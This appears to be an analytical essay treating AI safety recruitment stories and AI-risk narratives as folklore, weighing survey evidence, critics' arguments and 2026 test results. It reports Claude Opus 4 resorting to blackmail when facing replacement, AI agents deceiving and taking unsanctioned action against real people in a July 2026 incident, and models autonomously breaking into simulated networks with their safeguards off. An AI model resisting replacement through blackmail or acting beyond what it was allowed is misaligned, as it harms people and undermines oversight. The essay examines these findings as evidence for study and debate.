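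People's answers also depend on who is running the survey. The 2020 respondents knew that a funder would see their names. In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team running the survey was funding. Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* is an extreme example. It covers 63 British teenagers who already knew of effective altruism and had been offered places on Leaf's programmes, and Leaf was one of the most common places they had heard of it. 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and podcasts seemed less important to them than surveys of established members would suggest.

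The largest gap concerns people who heard the story and did nothing, or who disliked it and stayed away. To know whether a story enlarges the field, one would need

net effect = people who joined because of it − people who would have joined if it had not put them off

The surveys give a rough estimate of how many people the stories have drawn into AI safety research, but not of how many they have put off. The estimate is uncertain because someone who credits *Superintelligence* might have joined the field anyway after reading something else.

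Training programmes could answer this question much more easily than an author could, because they keep lists of the applicants they reject. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. MATS did publish a survey of its alumni, which 46 per cent answered. Of the respondents, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

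The audit proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, then checking who works in AI safety 18 months later. Nobody keeps a record of people who read *Superintelligence* and were unmoved. But student groups already hand out such books, and a group with too few copies could choose recipients at random, then look up the students who got a copy and those who didn't a few years later.

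### "How I came to take this seriously"

People in AI safety often tell one another how they got into the field. Folklorists call this kind of story a personal narrative, a first-person account that the teller refines by retelling it and adapts to what listeners expect. Asya collected eight of these stories, and they can be compared like variants of a legend.

In one recurring motif, people meet the idea years before they act on it. Adam, who now works at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it would not arrive in his lifetime. Ryan Kidd, who now helps to run MATS, read Yudkowsky's novel and LessWrong at school but did not expect human-level AI soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. Max did expect it soon as a teenager but did not know that anyone was working on the problem.

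All three then met people working on it. Adam joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. Max went to a retreat, was offered a teaching post, and stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area for six weeks instead of three days.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gives the account that comes closest to a book converting someone to AI safety. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. He began safety research on the side seven years later.

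The delay probably appears so often because it happened. It also makes the teller seem like someone who needed convincing, not someone who believed the first alarming book they read. The way Asya gathered the accounts may also have made them more alike. Asya wanted to show that recruitment programmes work, and had the language model Claude write the summaries, which could have left out details that didn't fit the pattern.

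People often use religious words to describe these stories. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of AI safety events described a survey of 70 people's attitudes to arguments about AI risk as essentially "what converted you". The joke doesn't make the belief religious. Doctors who say a childhood illness led them to medicine tell much the same kind of story, and people don't usually take it as evidence about whether their treatments work.

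### A shared canon

Stories that bring people in also help them recognise one another. A person who gets a joke about paperclips or a reference to Yudkowsky's Harry has probably read the same things as others in the field. Other professions have in-jokes and standard books, but people in AI safety often share friends, homes and funders as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher hiring for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet.

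In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community forms and maintains itself by studying four of its activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have merged several groups, including effective altruists and people concerned with existential risk, into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members bring its ideas into public debate from companies, universities and policy organisations.

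Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a tech company. One of Asya's real accounts is almost the same. Gabe received a copy of Ord's *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard, joined a small group that discussed existential risk in a dining hall, attended a workshop and a training course, and eventually went to OpenAI. A funder tells this story as a success, whereas Ahmed and colleagues tell it as a reason to look harder at the community's claims. Because they draw such different lessons, their agreement on the plot is fairly good evidence that people do take this path.

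Ahmed was blunter on a philosophy podcast, Overthink's *Episode 101*, where she listed *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's books and *The Precipice* as the community's "canon". Most recruits she noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. She was troubled that people built on one another's forum posts very quickly without peer review, and that a few rich donors and philanthropies paid for so much of the work. She also said that many researchers regard the work as pseudo-scientific and fear-mongering. That is a judgement on the claims themselves, and studying how a community spreads its ideas cannot settle whether they are right.

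When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained that they couldn't find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a more substantial reply and proposes a code of conduct for the field. It accepts that a close-knit community with its own jargon risks becoming a monoculture, but criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for setting no minimum standards for research. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their work, and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check and challenge their claims.

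Such rules would help with one danger of shared stories, which is that worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Transformer quotes a group of scientists who give this warning and compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. Folklorists would call the mistake quasi-ostension, and an outsider with access to the transcripts could catch it. The rules would have less effect on who joins the field, or on which questions seem natural to people who have all read the same few books.

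### Researchers who kept away

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

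Krueger has also explained on LessWrong how the site looks to established researchers. They see confident claims without the support they would expect, such as the claim that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do, which is close to the reasoning behind Roko's basilisk. Some conclude that LessWrong's users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident. The forum can therefore put off a professor who hasn't read Yudkowsky's novel, even though it draws in someone who has.

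Recruiters acknowledge that their work can put people off. Asya says it can do harm by misrepresenting key ideas to a broad audience and by alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, but believes the benefits have been larger. This is an informed opinion, as it doesn't rest on a count of the people alienated.

Interviews suggest that many AI researchers had never heard the argument for AI safety research, so it could not have put them off. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* summarises nearly 100 interviews by Vael Gates, in which only 39 per cent of AI researchers had heard of AI alignment. Some thought the work important and intended to do it, or had already tried. Others felt unqualified or wanted to see more published literature first, reasons that have little to do with disliking a story.

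Hobbhahn had similar conversations with more than 100 academics while he was a doctoral student. He found that the less experienced ones were more sympathetic, and that explaining worked better than trying to convince. It also helped to answer criticism openly and to send papers that academics already respected. His advice implies that how the story is told puts some scientists off as much as its content does. But he was an advocate reporting on his own conversations, and people may soften their objections when the person asking obviously cares.

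Academic opinion has shifted since these conversations. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and MATS applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Nobody has separated the stories' effect on this rise from the effects of better chatbots, new jobs and more funding.

### Coming in through the work

Some people became worried after watching the technology improve. Ahmed recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, sceptical people on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned. Adam had read the arguments, but the problem seemed increasingly urgent to him as language models improved. People like these may have first understood the danger through a story, then decided it was time to act when they saw what the models could do.

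Others move into AI safety from established careers in technology, policy, law, consulting and similar work. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with people making this move. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience, described it as the most complicated career change they had made. Hiring through friends may be part of the reason, since mid-career professionals are unlikely to have made friends in the field at college.

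AI companies both supply and hire safety researchers. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, came from leading AI companies. A respondent quoted in *Survey of AI safety* thinks most fellowships in the field act as internship programmes for these companies. A young engineer may apply for a fellowship because of a frightening book, because it leads to a well-paid job, or both. When explaining to a funder how they entered the field, they are more likely to mention the book than the job.

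### Does the story affect the work?

People who entered the field through *Superintelligence* might be expected to study how an AI could deceive its makers, while those who came from product teams might prefer to fix faults in existing systems. Hobbhahn's career fits the first expectation. He read the book, later concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it, and founded Apollo to do so. But he reached that conclusion after taking part in MATS, eight years after he received the book.

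None of the surveys described here connects how people entered the field with the problems they chose. Applicants to the summer 2024 MATS programme, when asked what research they favoured, put understanding existing models ahead of theoretical work, as did the mentors. But the organisers did not break down the answers by how applicants had first heard about AI risk.

Mentors and funding may influence whether people enter AI safety research more than any story does. Many newcomers now work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more cheerful explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There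 is free pizza."

A story could still do damage if people remember its conclusion but forget the reasoning. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes members of reading groups who skim the texts, notice their own confusion, and leave believing the conclusion anyway. It quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah's warning that incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs, "which lead to useless solutions". The popular paperclip story could easily have this effect, since a student who learned from it that the danger lies in badly worded commands might spend years trying to write clearer ones.

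To find out whether this happens, programmes could record each applicant's first contact with the subject and compare it with what they work on later. They would have to compare people who joined in the same year, because the earliest recruits had few sources besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and no large language models to experiment on. Comparing people across years would make differences caused by the state of the technology look like effects of the stories.

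## What the folklore reading can and cannot say about the risk

Frightening stories have brought many people into AI safety research, and some sceptics suspect that the danger is itself no more than a story. They point out that fears about AI resemble much older fears, and infer that the fears reveal more about people than about machines. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. Stories of AI catastrophe follow patterns much older than AI.
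2. Those patterns explain the fears, so people would be afraid whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. If people would be afraid either way, their fear is not evidence of danger.
4. The fears are therefore not evidence that AI is dangerous.
5. Governments and the public can therefore worry less about AI.

The fourth step follows from the first three, but the fifth does not follow from the fourth, because rejecting one piece of evidence leaves the question open. Writers who make the argument differ in how they support it and how far they take it.

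### Three versions of the argument

In her 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, Amanda Gefter suggests that people are scared by a machine that wants something, not by one that knows a lot. She thinks AI companies profit from this fear. She calls the stories that come from their system cards "marketing copy", because the companies publish the cards voluntarily and the cards make their products sound frightening. Melanie Mitchell, whom Gefter interviewed, cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's view that people have modelled the single-minded machine of the paperclip story on the large corporation, which pursues profit at any cost.

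Gefter also makes an argument about the machines themselves, taken from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, that doesn't depend on where the fears came from. A living cell must take in matter and energy while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because the words it produces don't keep it in existence. On this view, a system can't acquire a will to survive as a by-product of some other goal. Gefter concludes that people don't need to fear an AI developing such a will and tricking them to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to.

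A system could resist shutdown even if Di Paolo is right that a language model cannot care about surviving. Geoffrey Hinton told Gefter that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. Mitchell replies that a person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources. Anthropic's blackmail tests partly support both. The models left people alone when nothing threatened them or their goals, but Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement.

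Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, takes the argument all the way to the fifth step. Thelot finds six stages in religious stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the suffering, superintelligence is the Antichrist, and the researcher who aligns it is the rescuer. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed or pending predictions of the apocalypse, and concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy".

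The match is less close than it appears because Thelot combines the stories of two groups. The flawed human body and the promised escape from it come mostly from enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil, while the extinction comes from people who fear AI. Someone who wants companies to stop building superintelligence may not expect a utopia. The six stages also fit real dangers, such as asteroid impacts. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second.

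Thelot makes better use of the comparison when asking who would be saved. In Christian tradition, the Last Judgment separates the saved from the damned, and Thelot suspects that the technological paradise would also divide people, favouring those who could afford it. The question of who would be saved is worth asking whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the most careful case of the three in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Since the First World War, he argues, Westerners have nearly always believed that some technology was about to destroy civilisation. They feared new weapons in general, then worldwide radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming, and now they fear AI. He describes a cycle:

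1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, on weaker assumptions, which they still state.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years without an apocalypse, people lose interest. Nobody announces that it is off.

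The third stage is levelling and sharpening across a whole society, and much of what happened to *AI 2027* fits it. Landau-Taylor places the main error in the second stage, where "possible in principle" turns into "happening soon". But he also writes that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the trend. He therefore doesn't take the fifth step, although he doesn't think the technology of 2026 is especially close to destroying civilisation.

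The three writers disagree about which old pattern the fears follow. Thelot traces them to ancient religion. Landau-Taylor considers Christian movements that expected Christ to transform the world, but sets them aside because modern doomsayers expect technology to destroy it. Mitchell points to the corporation. All three influences could be real, but people find different origins for the same fear so easily that there is reason to be wary of any one of them.

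Landau-Taylor notes that robots have been rising against humanity in fiction since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, yet fear of AI became widespread only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The old stories may explain the form the fear took, but something else has to explain its timing, and the obvious candidate is that AI had improved.

### Description without debunking

Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance long before these essays. Thelot draws on Robert Geraci, who argued in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec promise a paradise much like the one in Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Geraci was describing how hopes for AI borrow from religion. Thelot, not Geraci, infers that governments should pay less attention to warnings, and so uses a study mainly of promises to judge dangers.

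Beth Singler is similarly restrained in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that its members consider secular. She focuses on the tension between LessWrong's open atheism and its users' return to an old religious argument, Pascal's wager. This helps to explain why the story caused such anxiety, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The argument is wrong because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, and that objection does not depend on any resemblance to Pascal's wager.

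### What an origin can show

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief because of where it came from. A man who fears a dog because of a childhood nightmare may still be facing a dangerous dog. His fear is poor evidence, though, and here the sceptics have a point. If people would tell stories about murderous machines in any case, the popularity of the stories reveals little about machines. The reasoning in general form is:

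odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of such stories if the danger is real ÷ chance of such stories if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people tell apocalyptic stories about 80 per cent of real dangers and 90 per cent of imaginary ones. Someone who gave the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real before hearing the story should lower that to about 9 per cent. To justify the fifth step, the sceptics would have to show that people tell such stories much less often about real dangers than about imaginary ones. None of the three essays includes an attempt to show this.

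Past failures might seem to supply the missing evidence. A crude method for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next prediction comes true as

(predictions that came true + 1) ÷ (all predictions + 2)

The rule gives 1/9, or about 11 per cent, for Landau-Taylor's seven earlier fears, none of which has ended civilisation. It would give 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent, for two hundred failed dates from a list like Thelot's. The rule assumes that all the cases are alike, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether a warning about AI belongs with warnings about weapons or with prophecies of the Second Coming, which is what the two sides disagree about. Another difficulty with counting failures is that if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list.

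Some legends turn out to be accurate. Travellers have long told a story about a hotel guest who complains of a smell and learns there is a corpse under the bed. In 2010, police in Memphis found a missing woman's body under the bed of a motel room that several other guests had rented since she disappeared.

Warnings can also come true in part. In a 1932 debate on disarmament, the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do most of the damage. Bombers did devastate cities, and Landau-Taylor credits the people who foresaw this. But civilisation survived, and within about a decade Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more inhabitants than before the war.

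### From TaskRabbit to Zero Energy

The same distinction is useful for AI. Popular accounts of the TaskRabbit test credited GPT-4 with a plan that the testers had supplied, so people who called the story exaggerated were right about GPT-4. Whether later systems could carry out a long plan unaided was a separate question that researchers could test.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated company networks. Before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level security tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices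 After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's warning that the network was an easier target than many real ones because it lacked active defenders and defensive tools.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test. The Zero Energy network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models also formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools.

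Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds. The lowest success rate that fits the result at the usual 95 per cent level is

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

So GPT-6.2 Astra would probably break into this network at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any login details. Even so, the institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

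Retellings began to diverge within a day. The headline *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run as if it were the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) uses the same figure, but its summary adds that the model succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) leaves out the time and stresses that the test failed to stop the models the first time anyone used it.

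According to Thesis9, some coverage also claimed that the model did in five hours what took humans five months. But people spent those five months designing and building the network, not trying to break into it. The five-hour figure is memorable, but it displaces more important facts, including some that make the result more impressive, such as the fact that nobody had planted a route.

Gefter's suspicion of marketing applies less here than to a company's system card, since the institute has no model to sell. It does have an interest in showing that its work matters, which is a reason to read its methods closely. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* discloses that in 10 of 122 of its own test runs in July 2026, with internet access on and misuse filters off, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, using deception without being told to. These runs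 resemble the popular TaskRabbit story more than the actual TaskRabbit test did, although the institute can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

### A capability is not a whole catastrophe

A person who hears about Zero Energy may take it as confirmation of the whole story in which AI escapes human control. The story has several steps, and the tests bear on them unequally:

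| Step in the story | Evidence from the 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| An AI system can break into a well-secured network by itself | Strong, for a simulated network with safeguards off |
| It can do so while people defend the network | None, because nobody was defending it |
| It acts for a purpose that nobody gave it | Little: people set the task, though in July agents chose means that nobody had approved |
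| People cannot stop it | Against, so far: staff contained the July incident within an hour of discovering it, though it had begun three days earlier |
| Humanity dies out or permanently loses control | None |

The effect on the whole story depends on how doubtful the first step was:

chance of the whole story = chance of the first step × chance that the rest follows

Suppose someone gave the first step an even chance before December and now regards it as certain. If they haven't changed their mind about the rest, their estimate for the whole story should double, perhaps from 2 per cent to 4, which is still far from proof. Someone who already took the first step for granted should hardly change their estimate.

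Evidence from outside the tests mostly concerns people who use AI to attack others. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change what they want. This is a serious danger, but it is different from the danger of a machine with its own aims.

### Reassuring stories are folklore too

If resemblance to an old story counted against a claim, it would also count against comforting claims. People also repeat "It's only autocomplete" and "every past panic was wrong" in several versions, dropping qualifiers as they do. The first is more of a saying than a legend because it has no plot, while the second has a simple one in which experts raise the alarm, the public panics and nothing happens.

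"It's only autocomplete" is partly true, because pretraining does teach a model to predict text. Gefter's variant in Quanta Magazine is that chatbots are improv machines that produce statistically likely words, and Hinton attributes another to linguists who see only "statistical correlations". The word "only" leaves out the later training and the software that can turn a model's words into actions. Even an accurate description of how a model produces text can reveal very little about what the model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra also produces its commands as text, and it broke into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

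Mitchell herself supplied the missing qualifier when she told Gefter that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Gefter quotes this, but then closes with a joke about the one AI horror story that would frighten her, in which a chatbot answers a request with "Not today." A reader who remembers the joke but forgets the warning will be less worried than Mitchell is.

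The claim that "every past panic was wrong" leaves out even more. In his version in Palladium, Landau-Taylor acknowledges that some people foresaw the bombing of cities. He also describes how people dealt with pollution by inventing filters and better landfills, which most wealthy countries made compulsory in the 1970s, and by replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In those cases the alarm may have helped prevent the harm, and a successful warning can look false afterwards.

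Some of the levelling occurs within his own essay. He credits the "normal operation of industry" with solving these problems, just before explaining that governments required the changes. He then writes that cities are no longer choked by smog, without repeating that he is discussing wealthy countries, and the description does not fit Delhi. Even in the best-known tale about false alarms, the boy who cried wolf, the final warning is true although the earlier ones were false.

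Reassurance can also go out of date. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the warnings (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, though it said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A week later the NCSC published its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Anyone who now repeats the September statement without its date is spreading false reassurance.

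The December result could itself become a comforting story. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off and warned that the results don't describe the public versions. Someone retelling it could easily turn this into "the safeguards stop it", but the institute did not test whether they do.
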